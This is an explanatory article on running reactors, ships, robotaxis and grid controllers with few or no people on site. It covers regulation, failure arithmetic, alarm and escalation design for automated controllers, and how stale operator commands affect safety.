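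The NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document that doesn't state official policy, distinguishes two ways of running a reactor without operators on site. It describes an autonomous plant as one that can operate and stay safe without a human operator, even when communication is poor or absent, and that compensates for failures by itself. In remote operation, people still run the reactor, but they receive its data and send commands from outside the site boundary, perhaps for several reactors at once.

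The difference between remote and autonomous operation matters most when the communication link fails, because a remotely operated reactor then has no operator, while an autonomous one keeps operating. A reactor can also combine the two: software runs it from minute to minute, and a person elsewhere decides how much power it should produce. If the software depends on computers outside the site, Oncken and colleagues treat the plant as remotely operated, because it has the same vulnerable link.

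### What a distant control room may command

Oncken and colleagues divide remote operation into five classes. Each class includes everything in the classes below it:

| Class | What the remote centre can do | Example | Prospects under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor only | Watch temperatures and power | Already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from an approved list | Set power to 80%, 90% or 100% | May be possible |
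| 3 | Control individual equipment that has no effect on safety | Start a pump in a water loop unrelated to safety | May be possible |
| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move control rods or drums | Probably impractical |
| 5 | Control the main safety systems | Operate the emergency core cooling | Probably impractical |

In Class 1, a device called a data diode lets data leave the reactor site and lets nothing back in. An attacker who took over the monitoring centre could therefore read the data but couldn't send the reactor a command.

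In Class 2, a person picks an action within an approved envelope. For example, an operator at the remote centre might request 80% power. The control system at the reactor checks the request against the reactor's current condition, and if the change is safe, a program already stored on site carries it out. An attacker could block the request or send it at the wrong moment, but the stored program should still keep the reactor within safe limits.

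In Classes 1 to 3, equipment or staff at the reactor take every safety action without needing a command from the remote centre, even if the remote operator falls asleep or the link breaks. In Class 4 or 5, the centre would control equipment that matters in an accident. NRC guidance recommends preventing remote access to the computers at the highest security level, which is one reason Oncken and colleagues consider Class 5 close to infeasible.

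A reactor with no operators on site might still have many other staff there. Oncken and colleagues assume that it would have to meet the security rules for existing power reactors, which require at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times. An alarm can alert remote staff to an intruder, but stopping one takes people on site. A main control room moved off site would also need bullet-resistant walls and guarded access, even though it played no meaningful part in the reactor's safety.

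*Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026) applies the classes to a real design. Idaho National Laboratory is building MARVEL, which will produce 20 kilowatts of electricity, and plans to run it at full power in 2028. Its engineers isolated the control network from all outside networks, and the laboratory is unlikely to let an external system connect to it digitally, which rules out Class 3. Class 2 may still be possible through an analogue connection, provided the remote centre stays within the laboratory's own network. Class 3 might also have been possible if the engineers had planned for remote operation from the start. The answer to the second question, whether installed equipment can do the job, can therefore depend on how the control network was wired years before the fault.

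### Reactors that need no timely decision

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive products of fission go on decaying. If nothing removes this heat, the fuel can melt. Let t be the number of seconds since shutdown and T the number of seconds for which the reactor ran beforehand. A common approximation is

decay heat ÷ full power = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

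For a reactor that has run for a year, this gives decay heat of about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. A large reactor with a thermal power of 3,400 megawatts would still produce about 36 megawatts after an hour, which requires a substantial cooling system. MARVEL, with a thermal power of 85 kilowatts, would produce about 0.9 kilowatts after an hour, less than many hairdryers use.

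Passive safety takes advantage of this. A passively safe reactor relies on natural processes such as gravity, expansion and convection to get through an accident, with no need for pumps or people. It typically works in three steps:

- As the fuel gets hotter, its physical properties change in a way that slows the chain reaction. If the power supply fails, the magnets holding the control rods also let go, and the rods drop into the core.
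- Hot coolant rises and cooler coolant sinks, so heat leaves the core without a pump. MARVEL's liquid-metal coolant circulates this way even in normal operation.
- The reactor vessel passes the heat to the surrounding air or ground.

A hypothetical reactor with 10 megawatts of thermal power shows why the third step can be enough. Its vessel loses a steady 100 kilowatts to the surrounding air. By the formula, decay heat exceeds 100 kilowatts for the first 81 minutes, and about 150 megajoules build up in that time. Ten tonnes of hot graphite in the core would absorb that by warming about 10 °C. After 81 minutes the reactor loses heat faster than it produces it and begins to cool. If the fuel can tolerate the extra 10 °C, no one has to make a decision about cooling, however long the operator takes to respond.

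Larger reactors with passive cooling may only postpone the need for human action. The AP1000's passive systems can cool it for 72 hours, which gives someone ample time to drive to the plant, but after that people need to replenish the cooling water.

The US rules for new reactors recognise designs that need nobody. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a section of the rules known as Part 53, a plant qualifies as a self-reliant-mitigation facility if it meets five criteria:

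- It stays within the safety limits without human action to control an accident.
- Its risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events without human action.
- None of the functions required for safety relies on a human action in the safety case.
- No credible human error can disable its safety features, and no equipment failure makes manual operation necessary.
- Its defence in depth, meaning its layers of protection against a single failure, doesn't depend on any important human action.

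The fourth criterion protects the plant against operator error as well as operator absence. An operator who misreads old data and sends the wrong command shouldn't be able to disable the cooling.

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. It supports a new kind of operator for these plants, the generally licensed reactor operator. Oncken and colleagues explained, when the rule was still a proposal, that these operators have fewer duties than ordinary reactor operators and no role in controlling accidents. The rule also supports smaller operating and security staffs, so not every future site may need the ten armed responders.

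The criteria concern the release of radioactivity and don't guarantee that the plant keeps working. A reactor that heats an Arctic village could shut down safely and wait a month for a technician, but the village would freeze long before then. Someone also has to check that the passive features are intact. If leaves or snow block an air duct, the vessel may lose heat more slowly than the designers calculated, and this may not be noticeable while the reactor is running normally.

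### The 2026 microreactor proposal

The NRC has since proposed a separate set of rules, known as Part 57, for the smallest reactors. It published the proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), on 1 May, with comments due by 15 June. An executive order requires the final rule by 23 November 2026, and its terms could still change before then.

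To qualify, a reactor would have to meet two limits, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. In an accident, the radiation dose at the site boundary must not exceed 1 rem, about what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor may also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium combined, which limits both the material that could escape and the decay heat.

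According to the NRC's summary of the proposal, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include equipment and procedures for remote or autonomous operation, and staffing rules would reflect the operator's smaller role. NRC inspectors would make targeted visits instead of working at the site full-time. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine.

Much of this remains untried. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in the world when the proposal came out, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*. The NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. Its staff had earlier planned to finish long-term guidance on reviewing plants that operate this way in summer 2027, so applications under Part 57 could arrive before the guidance is finished.

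### Running a reactor from another place

If a plant needs human action, its owner has to know how well people perform at a distance. In *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues examined this for the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory by comparing three hypothetical arrangements with a traditional control room. In the first, a distant centre only monitors the reactor. In the second, the centre controls the reactor, but staff in a full control room on site can take over. The third has no control room at the reactor, perhaps only a shutdown panel, and staff might travel there only when called.

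An operator has to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. An operator on site may hear a bearing grind or smell hot insulation, whereas a remote operator depends on the cameras and sensors that a designer thought to install. Hughes Green and colleagues expect remote operators to understand the plant differently, though not necessarily less, and to rely more on training and on their mental picture of the plant.

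Studies of remote air traffic control and shipping found that supervising more than one site at a time was difficult. A reactor operator might also confuse two units and send a command meant for one reactor to the other.

Having staff on site to take over avoids some of these difficulties but adds a handover. Both teams must agree on the state of the reactor and on who is in control. If red means "running" on one team's screens and "stopped" on the other's, they could seem to agree while believing different things about the plant's state.

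This evidence comes from other industries because there is little real experience of remote reactor operation. Hughes Green and colleagues report that NRC staff were still considering whether a safety analysis should rely on actions by a remote operator. Losing the link could endanger a plant that needs such an action during an accident, while the NRC's review of human factors can be much narrower for a plant that needs none. This gives developers a strong reason to choose passive designs over better remote control rooms.

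### Fires, floods and engine failures at sea

A cargo ship can be days from help, so its crew must fight fires and repair plumbing and machinery themselves. Under the IMO's code, a master ashore stays responsible for an uncrewed ship but can't physically fight a fire on board. Hughes Green and colleagues describe research on shipping in which remote piloting was typical in open water. Near the shore, where traffic is heavy and events move fast, skilled people on site did most of the work.

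An engine-room fire is one of the easier emergencies to fight from afar, because detectors and cameras can show it and carbon dioxide can smother it. An uncrewed ship can close the vents and release the gas at once, whereas a crew must first get everyone out of the room so that the gas doesn't suffocate them. But the ship carries a limited supply of gas, and hot metal can relight the fuel if air gets back in. On a crewed ship, people cool the surrounding walls with hoses and check the room before they ventilate it.

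A fire inside a cargo container is harder to handle remotely, because sensors on deck may miss it until it spreads, and neither gas nor water easily reaches the burning goods. It also endangers the crew, as in March 2018, when a fire on the container ship Maersk Honam killed five people on board. If the ship had been uncrewed, none of them would have been at risk, but nobody could have fought the fire by hand.

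With flooding, the third question often decides whether someone has to be on site. Suppose a ship's pumps remove 100 tonnes of water an hour. They can keep up with a leak of 80 tonnes an hour for as long as they have power. With a leak of 150, the water on board increases by 50 tonnes an hour, and if 600 tonnes would make the ship unstable, help has to arrive within 12 hours. A remote operator can close watertight doors to slow the spread. A crew might also be able to wedge timber into the hole and reduce the leak to a rate the pumps can handle.

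Mooring is a routine task that has traditionally required people to pass and secure heavy ropes. Some ports now use vacuum pads that hold the hull against the quay. Ships can do without a mooring crew only at those ports.

Engine failure is the case where owners most often propose a spare in place of a crew. A simple calculation shows how good the spare has to be. Take a 20-day voyage on a ship with two separate engines, each of which fails once in 100 days on average. The ship can continue on one. If the crew can repair a failed engine in half a day, the ship loses both only if the second fails during that half-day. With no crew, a failed engine stays broken until port:

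| Arrangement | Chance of losing all engines on one voyage |
|---|---|
| Two engines, with a crew who can repair them | 0.2% |
| Two engines, no crew | 3.3% |
| Three engines, no crew | 0.6% |
| Two engines that each fail once in 440 days, no crew | 0.2% |

Even with a third engine, the uncrewed ship is three times as likely to lose all power as the crewed ship. With only two engines, it would need engines more than four times as reliable to match the crewed ship. The calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, but a tank of dirty fuel could stop them all. On the other hand, it assumes that the crew can repair every failure, which no crew can do.

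MUNIN, a European research project that ended in 2015, designed an uncrewed bulk carrier and estimated that it might have about a tenth of the usual risk of collision and foundering, mainly because it would have no tired watchkeepers. Its plan still put people on board for the approach to port. In 2017 Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala reviewed reports of 100 shipping accidents and considered how each might have gone on an uncrewed ship. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but much worse consequences from accidents such as fires, because nobody would be there to contain them.

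If half as many accidents happened but each did three times the damage, total damage would rise by 50%. Neither study can settle whether the real figures are better or worse than that, because both rely largely on expert judgement and there is no fleet of uncrewed ocean-going ships whose record could confirm their estimates.

### Robotaxis that someone has to move

A stalled robotaxi is easy to detect from afar but often impossible to move remotely. A remote agent's advice won't help if the car has lost its connection, its main computer has failed or a passenger has left a door open. In those cases someone has to go to the car and drive it, tow it or shut the door.

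During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars needed at least 63 manual retrievals. If each took half an hour, including travel, ten crews would have needed more than three hours to finish them all, and firefighters whose engine is stuck behind one of those cars can't wait that long.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three that bear on emergencies:

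- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, over a two-way link.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to autonomous vehicles. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no others may enter.
- First responders must have access to a manual override, so that they can take control of a car themselves.

The 30-second rule covers only one part of the response time, the wait for someone to pick up. A quick answer would have helped during the blackout, but it wouldn't have freed a car that couldn't move. Similarly, the two-minute limit in the emergency-zone rule covers only the company's instruction to its fleet. The cars still have to find a way out through whatever traffic the emergency has caused, and a car that has already broken down can't leave.

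That leaves the manual override, which relies on a firefighter or police officer as the person on site. It works if the steering and brakes still function, the responder has learned how to use it and someone is free to drive. The regulations also require companies to update their training and plans for first responders every year. The DMV's summary mentions no deadline for a company's own staff to remove a disabled car.

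Companies will have to report when their vehicles get stuck. The data could show how often this happens on ordinary days and whether a company has enough people to collect the vehicles.

### Who does the work when the crew has gone

Companies that want fewer people on site argue that sensors and spare equipment do the same job more reliably. They say that sensors don't fall asleep and that an engine-room fire can't injure the crew if no one is aboard. Reactor developers have made this case to the NRC. They expect to run their reactors with few staff on site, with staff there only at intervals, or with none at all. Some want a fire brigade smaller than the usual five people. They believe existing guidance goes beyond what is needed for adequate protection.

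Opponents reply that some of the crew's work would fall to whoever is nearby. The attorneys general of nine states, including New Mexico and California, and the District of Columbia made this objection to Part 57 in June 2026. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they say that residents and workforces "will be the first line of defense in responding to radiological releases". They consider many of the designs experimental and complain that the NRC would let applicants choose too many of their own standards.

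The NRC can answer that a reactor must meet the 1-rem limit to qualify, so people outside the boundary should be in little danger. That is true if the calculation behind the limit is sound, but the states' doubts are partly about that calculation. The answer is less helpful to firefighters, who would have to cross the boundary. If the reactor has no fire brigade of its own, the nearest town's brigade may be the first to enter a building whose layout and hazards it has never seen.

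The companies' argument is strong for faults that pass the first two questions, because a crew adds little when a thermometer and a switch can deal with the problem. It is much weaker for tasks that require manual work. A second engine makes repairs less urgent and a passive reactor can wait longer for help, but both eventually need someone on site.

An owner can decide in advance who will help on site. A safety case should count on local help only if particular people have agreed to come, have the training and equipment, and can arrive before the system becomes unsafe. An agreement with the local fire brigade could meet this standard if the owner paid for the training and the brigade could refuse. Relying on a passing police officer to move a car doesn't meet it, because the officer may have a more urgent call.

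| Risk | What people or software can do from afar | Need for local presence |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping station loses its cooling | Shut the pumps down automatically | None to prevent the damage; a technician to repair the cooling before the tank empties |
| Hidden leak or blocked air duct | Little, unless someone has installed the right sensor | Regular inspections |
| Decay heat in a passively safe reactor | Nothing necessary | None in time to prevent an accident; staff to inspect, repair and restart it |
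| Intruder at a reactor | Detect and raise the alarm | Guards, at or near the site |
| Engine-room fire on a ship | Close the vents and release gas | Someone to check for re-ignition before opening the room |
| Fire in a ship's cargo | Detect it late and cool the outside | Firefighters, who may be days away |
| Flooding on a ship | Run pumps and close watertight doors | Only if the leak exceeds the pumps; then before the ship becomes unstable |
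| Ship's engine fails | Switch to another engine | A repair crew at the next port, or on board if the spare is not reliable enough |
| Mooring a ship | Use vacuum pads where the port has them | People to handle ropes elsewhere |
| Robotaxi unsure of a junction | Send advice | None |
| Robotaxi unable to move | Warn other cars and call for help | Someone to drive or tow it, quickly if it blocks an emergency vehicle |

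## When the controller should call for a person

The controller at an unattended site must detect that it needs help and call a person while there is still time to act. If a technician is fifty minutes away, for example, it must call early enough for her to arrive and save the water supply. It must also avoid calling so often that people stop answering.

### Four triggers and how each fails

A limit on a measured value is the easiest trigger to test. The pumping station's controller might call when the temperature reaches 70 °C, ten minutes after the cooling fails. But a thermometer stuck at 60 °C would never trigger the call, and a limit high enough to prevent nuisance calls delays the call by minutes that the operator needs.

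The controller can also call for a person when conditions fall outside those it was approved for, such as when a maintenance crew starts work, even if every reading is normal. This fails when the controller gets no signal that conditions have changed, as in the earlier cyber defence scenario where software mistook an approved data migration for ransomware.

A third trigger is uncertainty in the controller's model. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which deals with learned controllers for local power grids, distinguishes two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and may be high when the grid is in a state unlike the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, and more information can't reduce it. An operator who has seen a similar situation can supply missing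 knowledge, but she can't predict chance events.

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several neural networks on the same task and measuring how much their outputs differ. The networks may still give the same wrong answer, especially if they were trained on the same data. Attackers can also feed a grid controller false readings that get past conventional checks.

Finally, the controller can call for a person before any action that people can't undo, however certain its model is. This trigger misses a series of small steps that add up to an irreversible result. A controller that drains 1% of a full reservoir every hour could reverse any one hour's change, but after four days the reservoir is almost empty. Waiting for a person can also cause irreversible damage if the pumps burn out in the meantime.

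*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) recommends a similar mix of triggers for software agents: high impact, low confidence and unfamiliar cases. Combining triggers catches more faults but also produces more false alarms.

### The latest useful call

The controller has to call early enough for slow answers to arrive:

latest useful call = last safe moment − response time at the chosen percentile

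Suppose that half of the pumping station's operators answer within 8 minutes, 80% within 20, 90% within 25, 95% within 40 and 99% within 70. The last moment to start a shutdown is minute 25:

| Share of answers that must arrive in time | Latest useful call |
|---|---|
| 50% | Minute 17 |
| 80% | Minute 5 |
| 90% | Minute 0, when the cooling fails |
| 95% | 15 minutes before the cooling fails |
| 99% | 45 minutes before the cooling fails |

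No thermometer can give the warning needed for 95%, because the temperature hasn't started to rise by then. The owner would need an earlier sign, such as a cooling fan that vibrates or draws more current than usual. If the controller has to shut down at minute 22 to keep its safety margins, every call in the table must go out three minutes sooner.

Checking an alarm before calling also takes time. If the controller spends five minutes confirming that the temperature is rising, the operator has 20 minutes left, and the share of late answers doubles from 10% to 20%. Suppose there are twenty false alarms for each real failure, and the controller shuts down whenever nobody answers in time. Calling immediately for every alarm then leads to two needless shutdowns (20 × 0.1). If the five-minute check eliminated half of the false alarms, there would still be two (10 × 0.2), though the operator would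 get ten fewer calls. The check reduces needless shutdowns only if it eliminates more than half of the false alarms.

A clear question can reduce the work a person must do to answer it. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, give an example from air traffic control in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Software could ask the human controller whether to turn one of them left or right, but she would then have to study the traffic to see what each turn involved. It could instead ask whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow, and report that it has found no conflicting traffic there. She would then only have to decide whether to seek an exception from the neighbouring controller.

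Nylin and colleagues also set an earliest time for a call, because a problem forecast far ahead may never develop. Between the earliest and latest times, the software selects a moment when the person is less busy. If there is no such moment, it makes no call and uses the longer route that needs no exception. They intend this method only for cases where a missed answer somewhat reduces efficiency, and leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems. They tested the timing on a scripted traffic scenario, not with working air traffic controllers.

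### Why most calls can be false

Suppose that a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours. A detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours. In 1,000 hours it produces, on average, 0.99 real calls and 9.99 false ones:

share of calls that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) = 9%

The detector is right 99% of the time, yet about ten out of eleven calls are false because there are 999 fault-free hours for every hour with a fault. Catching every fault would hardly change this proportion. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of fault-free hours would make about half the calls real.

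A second detector helps more if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two thermometers beside the same hot pipe, for example, may give the same false reading. If the errors are independent and the controller calls only when both detectors report a fault, 91% of calls are for real faults, but the share of missed faults rises from 1% to 2%. Calling when any one of several triggers fires misses fewer faults but causes more false calls. Four independent triggers that each fire falsely in 1% of fault-free hours would produce about 39 false calls for every fault.

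### Alarm limits in process plants

ISA-18.2, an American standard for process plants, treats an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that needs no response therefore belongs in a log, and a hazard that leaves the operator no time to respond needs automatic protection.

The British guide EEMUA 191 adds limits on operator load. It rates a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. An operator should receive fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset. Before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes.

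With the detector above, a single pumping station would call about once in four days. An operator who watches 500 such stations would get a call every 11 minutes, which is already close to EEMUA's limit, and only one call every two hours would be for a real fault.

People respond less when most alarms are false. In an experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, participants knew that 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real. About nine in ten responded to roughly that share of alarms. If operators did the same when only 9% of calls were real, they would ignore about nine in ten real faults. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where 99% of the clinical alarms on the ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when more alarms that needed no action had sounded in the previous two hours.

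Christopher Wickens and colleagues found less harm in American air traffic control. In 2009 they examined 495 conflict alerts and judged nearly half of them false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but they found no evidence that staff there missed true conflicts or responded late to them. Air traffic controllers watch the aircraft on their own screens and often act before the alert. An operator responsible for 500 unattended stations has no such independent view, so the hospital is probably the better comparison.

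### A power-grid competition with limited attention

When a power line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines and may overload them, which can start a cascade of failures. The French grid operator RTE launched a competition in 2019 to see whether learned controllers could prevent this (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). In the 2021 edition, controllers also had to warn a simulated operator before they failed.

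Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the rules. Each controller ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps for 24 separate weeks, while an opponent cut a line about once a day. The alarms worked as follows:

- Attention: each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. The budget held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 a day, so a controller that called too often could not call again until it had recovered.
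- Timing: an alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem.
- Location: the alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid. Naming the wrong one cut its score by a third.
- Penalty: a controller that caused a blackout without a valid alarm lost 200 points. One that avoided a blackout got the full 100, whatever alarms it had raised.

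For a blackout with a valid alarm, the published formula is

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 or 0.67. The reported scores match a more lenient version that squares the fraction, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 56 instead of 40. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

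The competition had 100 participants. The two best controllers each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. In the eight weeks that each failed, the winner gave a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. Most of the invalid alarms came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. The scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area.

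The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test, so most of its alarms did not precede a blackout. Some of those may still have been reasonable, because the controller might have narrowly avoided a failure. The simulated operator never took over, so the results can't show whether a 35-minute warning would have prevented a blackout.

Marot and colleagues then tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. They paired it with a controller that did nothing and with one that simulated possible remedies:

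| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, controller that does nothing | Valid alarms, controller that tries remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Same, plus a forecast of what losing another line would do | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Improving a controller can make its old alarm rule worse. A rule that calls a person when load exceeds a limit predicts blackouts well if nobody acts, because an overload then usually leads to one. A capable controller fixes many overloads itself, so the rule often calls a person unnecessarily. The controller's remaining failures have more complicated causes that a single limit doesn't capture.

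### What followed the competition

The 2023 competition replaced the alarm with an alert. A controller had to warn that it might not cope if a particular line failed, which is easier than predicting a random attack. The score combined operating performance, alerts and use of renewable energy, according to Grid2Op (2023), the competition's simulation software. Grid2Op gives points for alerts only after an attack or a blackout, so a controller in training gets feedback rarely and late.

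The annual competitions ran from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Researchers have since built standard benchmarks on the same software. Competition results were hard to compare because every competition used different data, a problem *RL2Grid* (2025) addresses. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to several controllers that share a grid. With shared control, each controller might rely on another to call for a person.

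The closest successor is AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. In *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) describes the project's open-source grid assistant, whose alarm functions predict when the controller will fail and how uncertain it is. The project planned to integrate the parts on an RTE machine in April 2026. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, still lists smart alarm management among the assistant's future uses. The project's report to the European Commission, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), sets out 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and methods for measuring operators' workload and trust.

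AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced three contests for 2026, one in each field. Entrants in the railway contest, which Egli publicised in May (*Flatland-rl*, 2026), reschedule trains after unforeseen events.

### Predicting a learned controller's failures

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna (2024) collected about 40,000 data points from failed runs of three grid controllers and sorted the failures into five types. A separate model predicted the failure type with 82% accuracy and whether the grid would survive with 87% accuracy.

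These figures show that failures leave detectable signs, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of an alarm's usefulness. Suppose that one situation in a hundred ends in failure, and that the model misses 13% of failures and gives a false warning in 13% of the other situations. Only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. A model that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate, but it would miss every failure.

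A better-calibrated estimate would let the controller choose a threshold with a known error rate. One method is conformal prediction, which AI4REALNET's researchers have worked on. Engineers take, say, 99 past cases in which they know the right action and score how badly each right action fitted the controller's predictions. They sort the scores from best to worst and use the 90th as a cut-off. In a new case, the controller lists every action that scores no worse than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the list includes the right action at least 90% of the time. The controller acts if only one action is on the list and calls a person otherwise. In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues used this method in robots that plan with a language model, so that the robots would ask for help when instructions were ambiguous.

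The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the 10% of cases with errors could be mostly the dangerous ones. It also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a controller most needs help.

Language models can lose calibration in training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's average calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7% to 7.4% after the training that made it a better assistant. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions released in January 2025, every model tested at the launch had a calibration error above 70%, because they gave mostly wrong answers with high confidence. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly. But even perfect calibration on exam questions wouldn't show whether an agent can predict the consequences of deleting a file or closing a valve.

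*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent that checks its rules before every consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the decision to a person. The paper reports that, in its own case studies, this produced more consistent compliance than outside enforcement. It also notes that the same check can produce different rulings on different runs, and that malicious text can manipulate the agent. If an agent correctly refers 98% of the decisions that need a person, it has a 33% chance of missing at least one out of twenty. For actions that people can't undo, a fixed rule outside the language model is a safer way to trigger the call for a person.

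### One threshold, graded levels or adaptive thresholds

A single threshold is the easiest design to test and audit. It suits a hazard that one reliable measurement, such as the pumping station's temperature, can detect. The grid experiments are evidence against using a single threshold for a capable controller that can fail in many ways. This design also treats a slight suspicion and a near-certain emergency alike.

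Graded levels let the controller report weak evidence without demanding an answer. At the pumping station they might work like this:

| Level | Trigger | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The cooling fan draws unusual current | Adds a note to the operator's screen |
| Request | The cooling stops or the temperature rises steadily | Calls the operator and states when it will shut down if nobody answers |
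| Act and report | The reading reaches 82 °C | Shuts the pumps down, then reports this to the operator |

Some experimental evidence supports this design. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues had participants do a tracking task while receiving alarms that indicated how likely a problem was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. Alarm guides for process plants likewise recommend several priorities, with only about 5% of alarms at the highest. Grading fails if designers put too many alarms in the top level, or if operators learn to ignore the notes that could have given them more time to respond.

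Adaptive thresholds change with the operator's workload. The grid competition gives some support for pacing calls this way. The winner used less of its attention budget than the runner-up and had less than one unit left only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. But in one scenario, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

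Operators are often busiest because many things are going wrong at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose a regional power cut sets off alarms at 100 pumping stations, each with a 20% chance of being real. The controllers normally call the operator when the chance exceeds 5%, but raise the threshold to 30% once ten calls are waiting. The other 90 controllers therefore don't call, although on average 18 of their stations have a real cooling failure. Those controllers can still shut the pumps down, but customers lose their water two hours later if nobody sends a technician. The operator sees only ten calls. An attacker could suppress real calls in the same way by flooding the operator with false alarms.

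Thresholds that adapt to past approvals can also let harmful actions through. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate them. But if 1% of those actions are harmful, there is still a 37% chance that 100 in a row will be harmless. And the approvals are useful evidence only if the operator checked each action.

Adaptation is safest when the controller changes the order and timing of calls but keeps some thresholds fixed. The pumping station could delay a note about the fan when the operator is busy, but should still shut down at 82 °C and call the technician. The owner can also have the controller record every call it withholds and show the running total to a supervisor, who could bring in more operators.

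## How an override should work when the operator's picture is out of date

An operator who answers the controller's call sees the machine's surroundings as they were when it sent her the picture. A car moving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) travels 3.75 metres while a command takes 250 milliseconds to reach it. If the picture also takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and she needs a second to react, the car travels 22.5 metres between recording the scene and receiving her command. In that time, a pedestrian can walk two metres and step into its path.

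A command is stale if the situation changes before the command takes effect. A delay of minutes may be long enough for the situation to change completely.

### When a late command still helps

How long a picture stays useful depends on how quickly the scene changes. If relevant changes happen at random,

chance that the picture still holds = e^(−age ÷ average time between changes)

The age of the operator's picture is the time from when the sensors record the scene to when the command takes effect. At a junction where something important changes every 30 seconds on average, a picture half a second old is still right 98% of the time, one ten seconds old 72%, and one a minute old 14%. On Martian ground that changes once a year, a picture 45 minutes old is almost certainly still right.

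A command based on an out-of-date reading can do more harm than no command. Suppose the pumping station's operator answers the call at minute 15, but her screen has frozen and still shows 62 °C, the reading from minute 2, when the true temperature is 75 °C. She decides the alarm is false and orders the controller to keep the pumps running. If she had not answered, the controller would have shut the pumps down and lost 10 units. If her order cancels that shutdown, the station burns out 15 minutes later and loses 500.

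A late order to stop is usually safer than a late order to continue. Stopping works whatever has changed, as long as the machine has a safe state, whereas continuing is safe only if the way is still clear. The exception is a manoeuvre that the machine has to finish. If engineers had sent an engine shutdown order an hour before Cassini's burn at Saturn, because of a fault that the craft then fixed itself, the order would have arrived 24 minutes into the burn and could have ended the mission.

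### Driving, advising and setting goals

A person far away can direct a machine in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What the person sends | What the machine decides | Effect of an old picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | Steering and speed | Very little | The person steers from where the car used to be |
| Checked advice | An answer or a suggested path | Whether and when to follow it | The car can reject a blocked path, but may not recognise a wrong answer |
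| Goal-setting | A destination and limits | The route and every movement | Little harm unless the goal itself is out of date |

Direct control suffers most from delay. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had volunteers operate a remote arm with delays of up to about three seconds. The volunteers soon stopped moving it continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result, and moved again, so each movement added roughly one delay. Ten movements would take an extra half a minute with a three-second delay, and more than seven extra hours with the longest round-trip signal delay to Mars. This is why engineers give a rover a destination instead of steering it.

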